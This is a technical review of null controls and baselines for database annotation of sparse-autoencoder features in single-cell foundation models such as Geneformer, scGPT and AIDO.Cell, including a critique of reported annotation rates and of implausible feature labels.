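Several Geneformer features have labels that make little sense for the K562 cells they came from. Those cells included no neurons and had not been infected with herpes for the experiment. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) reports the label "Herpes simplex infection" for feature 1057 of layer 5 and an abbreviated "Neurodegeneration" label for feature 1295 of the first layer. *Causal circuit tracing* reports the label "Nervous System Development" for feature 146 of the first layer.

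The herpes label may come from zinc-finger genes, one of the largest human gene families. KEGG's map for herpes simplex virus 1 includes many of them, so a feature active on these genes could match the map even if none of the cells contained the virus. For example, if a term had 500 genes in a background of 15,000 and shared eight with a 20-gene list, the p-value would be about 0.0000001. All eight could be zinc-finger genes, but a reader couldn't tell that from the term's name.

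Proteasome genes could explain the other two labels. The proteasome is a large protein complex that breaks down unwanted proteins in all human cells. KEGG includes its genes in maps of several neurodegenerative diseases because the build-up of damaged proteins contributes to them. Reactome lists many of the same genes under nervous system development, as part of the signalling that guides growing nerve fibres. A feature that is active on proteasome genes could therefore receive either label in any type of cell.

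There is some indirect evidence that the "Nervous System Development" label may be wrong. The feature shares 140 terms with a feature for protein breakdown by the proteasome and 139 with another for protein breakdown more generally. Such a large overlap would be surprising if the feature's gene list consisted of neuron-specific genes, but not if it contained proteasome genes. Kendiukhov attributes the connection between these features to neurons' dependence on protein quality control. Since there were no neurons in the data, a simpler explanation is that all three features are active on similar housekeeping genes and one of them received a nerve-related label.

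The evidence for the other two labels is weaker. The "Neurodegeneration" feature also becomes more active as immune cells mature, which fits a general cellular process better than a brain disease but does not identify the process. Neither paper lists the top genes of these three features, so the zinc-finger and proteasome explanations remain possibilities. A reader could check them in the online atlas, which has a page for each feature, but the check has to use the right gene list. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* describes taking the 50 genes whose embedding vectors are most similar to the feature's direction, whereas the atlas lists the 20 most active genes.

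If the check confirmed the proteasome explanation, the researcher could easily find a better label by taking the genes that the list shares with the matched term and looking for the narrowest term that contains most of them. That term would probably be one for protein breakdown. The wrong labels here are noticeable only because they are so out of place in K562 cells. If a feature that tracks strong expression were wrongly labeled "translation", the label would look normal.

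## Null controls and baselines

A wrong label is hard to spot by eye when it is plausible for the cell type, so researchers need comparisons that could reveal the error. A null control runs the same annotation procedure on something that lacks the claimed property, such as random gene lists or an untrained model. If the control's annotation rate is nearly as high as the real one, the real rate is not evidence for that property. A baseline is a simpler method that may well find real biology, such as principal component analysis (PCA). Comparing results against a baseline shows how much the model or the SAE adds.

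The statement that a model has learned biology combines several claims, and each needs its own control:

| Control | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random gene lists of equal size | List lengths, database, background | Chance overlap, and errors in the test or its correction |
| Random lists matched on expression and detection frequency | Also how strongly, and in how many cells, the genes are expressed | Matches that come only from these two properties |
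| Databases with permuted gene labels | The real gene lists, and the sizes and overlaps of terms | Chance overlap, allowing for similar features and similar terms |
| Random directions in activation space | The model, the cells and the steps from activation to gene list | That any direction in the model would match as often |
| Raw neurons, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA) | The same | That simpler ways of splitting the activations match as often |
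| Gene modules computed from the expression data | The cells and the database | That the model adds nothing to the co-expression in the data |
| The same SAE procedure on an untrained model | The architecture, the cells and the SAE settings | That the matches do not depend on what the model learned |
| Repeated SAE training with new seeds | Everything except the random starting weights | That a feature is an accident of one training run |

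### Random lists and permuted databases

The simplest control is to replace each feature's gene list with the same number of random genes and repeat the annotation. If the researcher corrects for multiple testing separately for each feature, across all the databases, at most about 5% of the random lists should have a match. A higher rate points to a mistake, such as using software that discards terms with no overlap. The random genes should come only from those the model received. If the control and the original annotation both use a background that is too large, the control won't detect that mistake.

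Random gene lists matched for expression are a stricter control than lists drawn at random from all genes. The researcher groups genes by their average expression and by the number of cells that express them, then replaces each gene on a feature's list with a random gene from the same group. Suppose a feature's list contains 12 genes for ribosomal proteins. These genes make up a large part of the most strongly expressed group, so many of the matched lists will also match "translation", and the feature's own match is not unusual.

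This control can also be too strict. A feature that represents translation would have nearly the same gene list as one that only tracks strong expression, so both would fail. To tell them apart, the researcher could check whether the feature stays active on ribosomal genes in cells that express those genes weakly.

Some features track properties other than biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports both biological and technical signals among the SAE features of scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation.

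To permute a database, the researcher shuffles the gene names once, so that everything recorded for CDK1 might now belong to a haemoglobin gene. Each term keeps its size, and any two terms share as many genes as before. For a single feature, this is equivalent to drawing a random gene list. But if 200 features have similar lists of cell-division genes, a chance match for one is often a chance match for many, so the null rate varies more between permutations than it would between sets of independent random lists. Using independent lists as the null can therefore make the observed rate look more exceptional than it is.

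The researcher can also shuffle names only among genes with similar numbers of annotations. Well-studied genes then swap names only with other well-studied genes, so the control measures how many matches they would produce by chance.

Shuffling labels can also show that a difference between two methods is not biological. Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026), in *MorphoHELM*, examined scores for how well a method groups microscope images of cells by treatment. One large test had more than 80,000 groups, some with only two samples. When Hayir and colleagues shuffled the treatment labels but kept the experimental batches intact, the gaps between methods' scores stayed the same. The gaps reflected the number of dimensions in each method's output and the correlations between those dimensions.

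Random gene lists, matched gene lists and permuted databases all break the link between co-expression and database terms. A feature that captures only co-expression will therefore appear significantly enriched against all three controls.

### From null runs to a p-value and a corrected rate

Suppose a researcher repeats a null control $B$ times, and $b$ of the results are at least as extreme as the real one. The empirical p-value is

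$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B} .$$

If none of 999 permuted databases gives an annotation rate at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001. If 14 do, it is (14 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.015. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real result among the possible results and prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of permuted databases could justify. With only ten permuted databases, the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

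The formula works for any result, but testing a single match can take many runs. A match that has to reach a p-value of 0.00001 needs at least 99,999. The researcher can use fewer runs by reducing each list to one number, its smallest p-value with any term. Comparing a feature's smallest p-value with those of 999 null lists gives one empirical p-value per feature, which already accounts for the number of terms and their overlaps. A Benjamini-Hochberg correction then accounts for the number of features. If 2,000 of 4,000 features pass, the cut-off for the last of them is 0.025, and 999 runs can give p-values as low as 0.001.

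A small p-value for the annotation rate doesn't mean that the rate is far above the null. With thousands of features, 8% against a null rate of 5% could easily be significant. The size of the difference matters more. To account for it, the researcher can reuse the formula for chance annotation, with the average rate in the null runs, $A_0$, in place of the theoretical limit:

$$\pi = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0} .$$

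As before, $A$ is the observed annotation rate and $\pi$ is the share of features with a real match that the test detects. When $A$ is 60%, $\pi$ is 58% for a null rate of 5%, 50% for 20%, and 33% for 40%.

The estimate assumes that features without a real match pass the test as often as the null lists do, so the null lists must resemble those features' gene lists, including in length. If the features' lists are long and made up of strongly expressed genes, while the null lists are short and random, the null rate is too low and the corrected share is too high.

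The null run must also use the significance cut-off from the real analysis. This is easy to get wrong when one correction covers all features. In the example with 20 million tests and 20,000 matches, the cut-off was 0.00005, and about 19% of features with no real match had a chance match. If the researcher reapplied Benjamini-Hochberg to a null run, the cut-off would stay near 0.0000000025 because there would be few matches to raise it. The null rate would then be close to zero, so the formula would remove almost nothing.

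Calling a match "real" means only that it can't be explained by the control alone. If the control is a set of random gene lists, confounded and generic matches also count as real.

### Neurons and ICA in AIDO.Cell

Yanovsky's thesis project on AIDO.Cell features, described in *Dissecting AIDO.Cell* (2026) and documented in a series of posts, reports the features' annotation rate alongside a baseline. AIDO.Cell receives all of the roughly 19,000 human genes for every cell, unlike Geneformer and scGPT. One of the posts, *Project overview* (2026), explains that the model was chosen because this keeps its features from depending on which genes someone selected as input.

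Yanovsky trained a TopK SAE on layer 12 of the version with 100 million parameters, using PBMC3K, a public dataset of circulating immune cells. The SAE had 5,120 features, eight times the number of neurons in the layer, and kept 32 active at a time. Yanovsky built each feature's gene list from its average activation on each gene, used the participation ratio to set the list's length, and tested the lists against Gene Ontology at a corrected threshold of 0.05. About 64% of the SAE features had at least one match, compared with about 34% of the layer's raw neurons.

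Yanovsky also compared how specific the matches were, scoring each feature by the highest information content among its matched terms. The SAE features scored higher than the raw neurons (p < 0.001). But when Yanovsky split the same activations with ICA, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, the distribution of scores was nearly identical to that of the SAE. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* therefore claims greater specificity only over raw neurons.

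In the study, 64% of individual SAE features match Gene Ontology terms, compared with 34% of individual neurons. This fits the idea that neurons are polysemantic, and it makes the SAE features more useful to someone who wants labels. But both come from the same trained model, so the gap is not evidence that AIDO.Cell has learned biology. The neurons' 34% also shouldn't be used as the control rate in the formula for the corrected share. That would give 45%, but the formula assumes the control's matches are spurious, and many of the neurons' matches may be real.

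Differences in list length may also explain part of the gap. Neurons that are moderately active on most genes would have much longer lists than sparse features, but the post gives the distribution of lengths only for the SAE features. Length could also affect specificity. So could the number of matches, because a feature with 50 matches has more chances of a high maximum than a feature with two.

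The most important missing result is the annotation rate for ICA components. If they matched as often as SAE features, the SAE would have no advantage on either measure, though it would still provide many more features. Standard ICA produces at most one component per neuron, for a maximum of 640 here.

Two other results in the post are less informative when compared with a null control. The post reports that 93% of feature pairs share no top genes and concludes that the features represent distinct concepts. But two lists of 25 genes (about the median length) drawn at random from 19,000 would share none about 97% of the time. The post also groups features by linking those whose gene lists overlap by more than 0.2. It finds that matched terms overlap far more between features in the same group than across all pairs (0.247 against 0.018). This adds little, because features that share genes will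 share terms almost automatically.

One of the example labels is "Germinal center formation". Germinal centres form in lymph nodes and similar tissues, not in circulating blood, so the feature more likely reflects genes that B cells express in general. *Project overview* notes that the data contain no tissue-resident cells, that Gene Ontology is biased towards well-studied pathways, and that no second model confirms the results.

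### Baselines that leave out the model

Researchers can also look for groups of genes directly in the expression data, without the model. For example, they can calculate the correlation between every pair of genes across the cells, cluster the genes into modules and test each module against the databases. If the modules match as often as the features, and match as many different terms, the matches are not evidence that the model adds anything. Cui and colleagues made a similar comparison and found 22 pathways with scGPT's gene vectors that a co-expression network missed. A comparison with SAE features should use the same list lengths, background genes and cells for both the modules and the features.

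Simple methods are serious competitors in this field. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, compared several ways of turning a cell's expression into an embedding. Their first score measures how much the embeddings retain about which gene an experimenter had altered and about relations between genes. The second measures how well embeddings keep cell types apart while mixing cells from different batches:

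| Embedding | Altered genes | Cell types and batches |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on expression data | 35.3 | 51.0 |
| AIDO.Cell, 100 million parameters | 32.6 | 49.1 |
| scGPT, public version | 24.8 | 48.7 |
| Untrained encoder | 19.3 | 45.7 |

PCA beat both foundation models on both scores, even though Bendidi and colleagues fitted it on only 1.4 million expression profiles and the public models were trained on tens of millions of cells or more. The untrained encoder, with random weights, scored nearly 46 for cell types and batches, so a score of 49 doesn't show a great deal of learning. These scores measure the quality of whole embeddings, so they don't predict how often PCA components or an untrained model's features would match a database.

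### Untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what happens to SAE features when the language model has learned nothing. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
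- a model with random weights in its layers but the trained token vectors;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that even the same word looks different each time.

They trained TopK SAEs on activations from 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features from each. As in Cunningham and colleagues' work, language models wrote and tested a description of each feature. Here, the models tested the description by judging whether marked words in new texts activated the feature.

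For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noise inputs scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did somewhat worse than the trained ones. A feature can therefore score high without any learning, as long as the same token produces a similar activation each time. For example, a feature active on the word "river" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

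The features did differ in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues found that this spread increased in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features. It stayed low in randomised models because most features responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one on a one-layer transformer and one on chess games, in which trained models did clearly better than random ones. The control is worth running because its outcome varies between studies.

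This result is directly relevant to single-cell models because their tokens are genes. But a description of one word is easier to satisfy than a database match, which requires several related genes on the same list. The outcome would probably depend on what the researcher randomises.

If all the weights are random, including the gene vectors, related genes would be close together only by chance. A feature would respond to one gene or a few, and the rest of its top-20 list would be nearly arbitrary. Some features might still track expression level and match "translation", because the model would receive information about expression through the order of genes in Geneformer and the expression bins in scGPT. If the researcher keeps the trained gene vectors and randomises only the layers, related genes may already be close together at the input, and a random network would preserve some of that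 structure. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters, while randomising only the layers tests whether the trained layers add anything to the gene vectors.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run an untrained-model control for the database annotation of single-cell SAE features. The AIDO.Cell study compares only ways of splitting a trained model's activations. The control would need no new biological data, only a second set of SAEs trained on the same cells. Until someone runs it, nobody can say how much of any annotation rate for these models depends on the models' training.

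### Random directions

A researcher can test the SAE itself by replacing its features with random directions in the trained model's activations. For each direction, the researcher projects the activation at every gene position onto it, keeps roughly the top 0.7% of positions to match the SAE's sparsity, and builds the gene list as usual. This control may well produce real matches. Geneformer produces similar vectors for the same gene in different cells, so if co-expressed genes also have similar vectors, even a random direction will tend to put them on the same list.

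*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test on language models. It compares normally trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with SAEs that had one part restricted during training. In the "frozen decoder" version, the feature directions are random and never change. In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that determine when a feature is active are random, apart from a learned threshold. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

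These results are for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping features changes one fact in the model's output without changing others.

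| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, a direction of length 1 still has a component of length 0.6 set by training. Still, the results show that a good score on these measures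 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, because an SAE with largely random parts can achieve most of the same score.

A test on artificial data supports this. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK, the type used for Geneformer, scGPT and AIDO.Cell, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common. If the same holds for cells, an SAE could reconstruct activations well and still lack features for processes that few cells carry out.

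### New seeds and larger dictionaries

An SAE starts from random weights, so a different seed can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order. They paired the 32,768 features of one with those of the other to maximise the average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

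Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the Pythia model with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older type of SAE did.

Unshared features had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, although its closest partner in the other SAE had a different meaning. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features and includes others that a new run might not reproduce. For a single-cell model, a researcher who wants to rely on one labelled feature should train several SAEs and check that a similar feature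 reappears with the same label. A stable annotation rate would not be enough, because the rate can stay the same while the annotated features change.

Paulo and Belrose also found that the shared fraction falls as the dictionary grows. Larger dictionaries cause another problem when a study reports how many terms have a matching feature, or how good the best match for each term is. Suppose a term with 150 genes matches an unrelated feature by chance with a probability of 0.000041, the figure for four shared genes. The probability that at least one of $M$ independent features matches it is

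$$1 - (1 - 0.000041)^M .$$

This rises from 2.6% for the 640 neurons of an AIDO.Cell layer to 19% for its 5,120 SAE features and 57% for a dictionary of 20,480. At a fixed cut-off, the annotation rate does not grow this way, because each extra feature also adds to the denominator. The comparison of 64% with 34% therefore avoids this problem, but comparing how many terms the features and neurons cover would not.

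*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for dictionary size when comparing models of tissue images. Vilars and colleagues trained an SAE on each of 11 models and looked for features that track 52 cell types across tissue sections, using measurements of marker genes on the same sections to locate the cells. Each cell type's score comes from its best match, so a larger dictionary has more chances to score well, and the dictionaries range from 6,144 to 20,480 features. To make the comparison fair, they clustered each model's features into 3,000 groups and scored the groups.

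The average score rose from 0.08 with 50 groups to 0.23 with 500 and 0.31 with 2,000, but was only 0.32 with no grouping. Part of the early rise must come from separating features that coarse groups mix together, rather than from extra chances to match. Without grouping, increasing the dictionary from four to sixteen times the embedding's size raised the average only from 0.309 to 0.322. The extra chances did little harm here, possibly because the score subtracts a penalty when a group also follows other cell types.

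The same benchmark includes a control for the effect of training on tissue, because three of its 11 models had learned from ordinary images instead. These three scored 0.21 to 0.23, nearly two-thirds of the average for the eight pathology models, which scored 0.30 to 0.37. For B cells they did just as well as the pathology models, so ordinary image features are enough to explain a pathology model's match with B cells.

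### Features that pass the null controls

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) examines what remains uncertain after researchers apply null controls. One of its experiments shows why the controls are necessary. A common measure of similarity between two networks' activations doesn't depend on the proposed mapping between them, so randomly rotating the mapping doesn't change the score. For protein language models, a test that relied partly on this measure accepted 12 of 15 null mappings.

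The experiment on SAEs shows why passing a control is not enough. It used TopK SAEs trained on four layers from two Pythia models. Each feature was linked to the next token (a word or piece of a word) that was most over-represented where the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as frequent there as in the text overall. The experiment also included four null features for each layer: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 null features failed the test, as they should.

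The paper then removed the contribution of each of the 150 most strongly enriched features in each layer from the model, one feature at a time. If a feature's label is causally correct, removing the feature should harm the prediction of the linked token more than other predictions. The controls were features with similar activity but different labels. Of the 405 features with enough data and a suitable control, 45% passed this test, compared with 0.5% of the controls.

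The enrichment test is therefore informative, but 55% of the features it accepted failed the removal test. Some of those labels may still be right, because the removal test can miss real effects. How often it does so was checked by removing directions that should influence the token by construction. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the enriched features passed it. In the larger model, the directions often had the wrong effect, so they couldn't be used to check the test. Switching features on where they are normally silent had the expected effect for 65% of them, and 70% passed at least one of this test and the removal test.

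These percentages concern tokens in small language models, not database terms, but the same problem applies to both because a null control can rule out only the alternatives it includes. The 16 null features were easy to reject, and even the noisy copies kept little of the original feature's enrichment. A harder null for a single-cell model would be a feature that groups co-expressed genes but plays no part in the model's predictions. Its gene list would be coherent, and its database match would be highly significant and stronger than those from random lists, permuted databases and probably random directions.

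## Annotation rates reported for Geneformer and scGPT

The atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features, which dates from March 2026, reports that 52.4% of Geneformer's active features have at least one match, compared with 31.0% for scGPT. Both rates come from the same annotation procedure: 20 top genes per feature, a one-sided Fisher's exact test and a Benjamini-Hochberg FDR of 0.05. The models, cells and SAEs behind the two rates differ:

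| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2,000 K562 leukaemia cells | 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells |
| Gene positions per layer | 4,056,351 | 3,561,832 |
| Positions used to train each SAE | 1 million | All |
| Layers, each with its own SAE | 18 | 12 |
| Features per SAE | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Share of features active at one position | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Active features in all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
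| Active features with a match | 43,241 | 7,595 |
| Annotation rate | 52.4% | 31.0% |

The K562 cells came from a large gene-knockdown experiment, but the atlas uses only the control cells, which had no gene knocked down. The scGPT cells came from Tabula Sapiens, a public collection of cells from many human organs.

The Geneformer half of the atlas also capped the number of input genes, which affects the background for the overlap test. Kendiukhov explains in *Causal circuit tracing*, which prepared cells in the same way, that each cell supplied at most 2,048 genes, half of what Geneformer accepts. The K562 cells averaged 2,028 genes, so most of them probably reached the limit and may have expressed considerably more genes than the model received. Genes left out of the input for every cell do not belong in the background.

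### The profile across layers

Geneformer's annotation rate ranges from 45% to 59% across layers. The atlas describes this profile as U-shaped. In its explanation, early layers represent molecular programmes, which match the databases well, while middle layers form more abstract representations, which match less often. Later layers become specific again and then prepare the model's prediction.

The supplement in which Kendiukhov gives detailed counts allows a check. These are the figures for four layers, numbered from 0:

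| Layer | Active features | Features with a match | Annotation rate | Matches | Matches per annotated feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,608 | 2,702 | 58.6% | 23,959 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4,576 | 2,383 | 52.1% | 17,865 | 7.5 |
| 11 | 4,598 | 2,583 | 56.2% | 19,943 | 7.7 |
| 17 | 4,580 | 2,154 | 47.0% | 15,764 | 7.3 |

The rate falls, rises and then falls again, ending lower in the last layer than in layer 5. The number of matches, which is available for all 18 layers, follows the same pattern. It drops from 23,959 in the first layer to 15,470 in layer 7, rises to 19,943 in layer 11, and is between 15,500 and 16,100 in the last three layers. The profile is roughly U-shaped over the first 12 layers, but over the whole model it is a decline interrupted by a rise in the middle.

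Layer 11 also fits the proposed explanation poorly. If abstract features match less often, a layer with especially abstract themes should have a low annotation rate. The atlas groups features that tend to be active together, and the themes of these groups shift from molecular machinery in the first layer to broad, integrative programmes in layer 11. But layer 11 has one of the higher annotation rates.

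Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome all show the dip and the partial recovery, but this is weak confirmation because the three tests use the same gene lists and the databases share much of their evidence. The correction for multiple tests may also exaggerate the differences between layers. If it was applied to each layer separately, a layer with many strong matches would have a higher p-value cut-off, which would let through more weak matches too.

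Some of the variation may come from the SAEs. Kendiukhov compared feature directions across layers and found that only 114 of the 4,608 features in the first layer (2.5%) had a close counterpart in the next (cosine similarity above 0.7). By layer 12, none did. Kendiukhov interprets this as a radical change in the model's representations. Some turnover would occur even without such a change, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds shared only 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B and 42% in the smaller Pythia model. The gap between 2.5% and 30% suggests that much of the change is real, though the models and matching methods differ. A difference of four or five percentage points in annotation rate between two layers is hard to interpret without knowing how much the rate varies between SAEs trained on the same Geneformer layer.

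### Which databases supply the matches

The atlas gives a total of 336,067 matches for Geneformer. Kendiukhov breaks the results down by database, and four of the six counts add up to exactly that total:

| Database | Significant results | Share of the 336,067 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Reactome | 154,253 | 45.9% |
| Gene Ontology processes | 145,106 | 43.2% |
| KEGG | 34,486 | 10.3% |
| TRRUST, sets of targets | 2,222 | 0.7% |
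| STRING | 3,924 | Not in the total |
| TRRUST, individual pairs | 562 | Not in the total |

Researchers annotated the features against five databases, but Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome supply 99.3% of the matches. At most 4.8% of the active features have a STRING result, a limit that assumes each result belongs to a different feature. The same calculation gives at most 3.4% for TRRUST, counting target sets and pairs together. A typical feature therefore has no match in STRING or TRRUST, and no more than 3.4% of the features can have matched all five databases.

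The results are similar when each annotated feature counts once. For layer 11, the supplement lists the top database for each of the 2,583 annotated features: Gene Ontology for 1,456, Reactome for 785, KEGG for 278, TRRUST for 60 and STRING for four. The annotation rate therefore includes STRING results and individual TRRUST pairs, although the total number of matches does not. This inconsistency has little effect, since the rate for this layer would fall from 56.2% to 54.8% if all 64 features with STRING or TRRUST as the top database lost their annotation.

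The low number of STRING results is puzzling. STRING imports associations from KEGG and Reactome and gives them high scores, so a list that shares five genes with a pathway should often contain several linked pairs, and features with pathway matches should often pass a test for links. In *Causal circuit tracing*, Kendiukhov counts STRING associations with a score of at least 0.7, a threshold that curated associations should still meet. The low number is probably due to the design of the atlas's STRING test, which the atlas's methods section does not describe.

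The TRRUST results show that a high percentage can mean little without a baseline. At layer 11, 64.5% of the gene lists contain at least one known transcription factor, although the layer has only 112 matches with sets of targets. If 5% of the genes available to the lists were transcription factors, $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of random 20-gene lists would also contain at least one. About 7.5% would contain three or more, only slightly below the observed 9.2%. The true share may differ from 5%, but a researcher would need to know it to interpret the 64.5%.

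### How many features chance could annotate

The reported numbers are enough to estimate how many features chance matches could affect. With an FDR of 5%, up to about 16,800 of the 336,067 matches could be false. Under a single correction for all features and databases, the expected number of chance matches per feature is at most

$$\lambda = \frac{0.05 \times 336{,}067}{82{,}525} \approx 0.20 .$$

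If these matches spread evenly and independently, a feature with no real match has a probability of $1 - e^{-0.20}$, or about 18%, of having at least one. The formula for the corrected rate then gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.524 - 0.184}{1 - 0.184} \approx 0.42 .$$

On these assumptions, about 42% of the features have a match that isn't due to chance. Another 11% or so, nearly 8,900 features, count as annotated only because of chance matches, and they make up about a fifth of all annotated features.

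This calculation is an illustration. It shows how much chance annotation the reported FDR would permit, and nobody has measured the actual null rate. Overlapping terms concentrate chance matches in fewer features, and p-values for short lists jump in large steps, so the true number could be well below the limit. The result also depends on which tests shared a correction, which the atlas does not state:

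| Tests corrected together | Limit on chance annotation | Corrected rate for Geneformer |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, all databases | 5% | 50% |
| All features, all databases | 18% | 42% |
| One feature, one database | 23% | 38% |

For scGPT, a limit of 5% would lower the rate from 31.0% to 27%, and a limit of 23% would lower it to 11%. Chance could account for a larger share of the reported rate when that rate is lower.

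Correcting each Geneformer layer separately would give limits on chance matches of between 16% and 23% for the four layers in the earlier table. The corrected rates would be 46%, 42%, 46% and 37%, so the dip at layer 5 and the drop at the end would remain even if chance matches reached these limits.

Co-expression or an overly large background can make the p-values too small, in which case none of these limits holds. The atlas does not state its background. The corrected rate still includes confounded and generic matches.

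Null controls could settle much of this, but the March 2026 version of the atlas reports no annotation rate for random gene lists or for an untrained model. Its closest baseline is a comparison with singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA. Only 0.2% of SAE features point in nearly the same direction as one of the 50 strongest SVD directions in their layer's activations, and the other 99.8% carry 98.7% of all annotations. The atlas concludes that standard methods would miss nearly all of the biology in the model.

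That conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison never annotates the SVD directions. Even if each of the 50 directions had one closely aligned feature, 98.9% of the 4,608 features would have no counterpart and would count as "invisible" to SVD. If the 0.2% of features that align with SVD directions carry 1.3% of the annotations, they have roughly six times as many annotations each as the rest. SVD directions might therefore match the databases very well, which would be easy to check by running the annotation procedure on them.

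*Causal circuit tracing* does include a permutation control, but it tests how often connected features share a database term, not the annotation rate. Kendiukhov switched off one feature at a time and recorded which later features changed. For Geneformer on K562 cells, 52.4% of the connections between annotated features linked two that shared a term, which is by coincidence the same figure as the annotation rate. Shuffling the sets of terms among the features of each layer reduced this share to 8.5% on average. The shuffle leaves every feature's set of terms intact, including any false matches, so it can't test the annotation rate.

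The 52.4% applies to features that Kendiukhov had chosen for their many strong matches, while two random draws of 20 features from the annotated pool gave 21.5% and 26.3%. Part of the difference is probably mechanical, because a feature with more than a hundred terms will share one with many other features. The random draws are therefore the fairer comparison with the shuffled result, which they exceed by a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. Kendiukhov recommends also reporting the result for random features when interpreting a well-annotated subset.

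### Comparing the two models

The annotation rates of 52.4% for Geneformer and 31.0% for scGPT reflect many differences other than what the models have learned, so they don't show that Geneformer has learned more biology.

The choice of cells probably raises Geneformer's annotation rate relative to scGPT's. The K562 cells used for Geneformer all belong to one dividing cell line, so the differences among them involve processes such as cell division and DNA repair, which the databases cover densely. Kendiukhov notes that the best-annotated Geneformer features concentrate on such housekeeping processes. The cells used for scGPT belong to 56 types from three kinds of tissue, and much of the variation among them is between cell types. Gene Ontology's process branch has no terms for cell types, so a feature that identifies kidney cells might match nothing.

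Another result from the atlas loosely supports this reading. At layer 7 of scGPT, 99.0% of the features are significantly more active in at least one of the 56 cell types. Many of those features may lack a database match, so a feature without a match can still reflect differences between cells. But a test that 99% of features pass does not separate good features from poor ones. Each feature has 56 chances to pass, and nearly any feature whose genes vary between tissues would pass.

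The models' inputs also differ. Geneformer's vocabulary contains only protein-coding genes. scGPT's has about 60,700 tokens, roughly three times the number of human protein-coding genes, so most must be other entries. The databases cover these poorly, and some could appear on a feature's list. scGPT also received at most the 1,200 most strongly expressed genes in each cell, which limits its lists to a different set of genes from Geneformer's.

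scGPT may also have received its expression values in an unsuitable form. Cui and colleagues trained the model on bins that rank each gene's expression within its cell. In *Causal circuit tracing*, Kendiukhov describes giving scGPT continuous, log-normalised values and says the atlas used the same preparation. If the values were not binned, the model received a kind of input it had not seen in training. Its activations might then be less informative than usual, and a low annotation rate would partly reflect how the experiment was set up.

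The SAEs also differ in dictionary size. Both keep 32 features active at each position, but scGPT's dictionary is less than half the size of Geneformer's, so its average feature is active at more than twice as many positions. This could make scGPT's features broader and their top 20 genes less coherent. *Causal circuit tracing* reports a comparison that reversed after adjustment for dictionary size. Switching off a feature had a larger average effect on later features in scGPT (1.40) than in Geneformer (1.05), but after Kendiukhov scaled the effects by dictionary size, scGPT's average fell to 0.62 and Geneformer's stayed at 1.05. Other scaling rules are possible, so the comparison reflects this choice as well as the models.

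Geneformer and scGPT both learned by masked prediction, although the atlas also lists next-token prediction in Geneformer as a difference between them. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes even the original six-layer Geneformer as learning to recover masked or corrupted genes.

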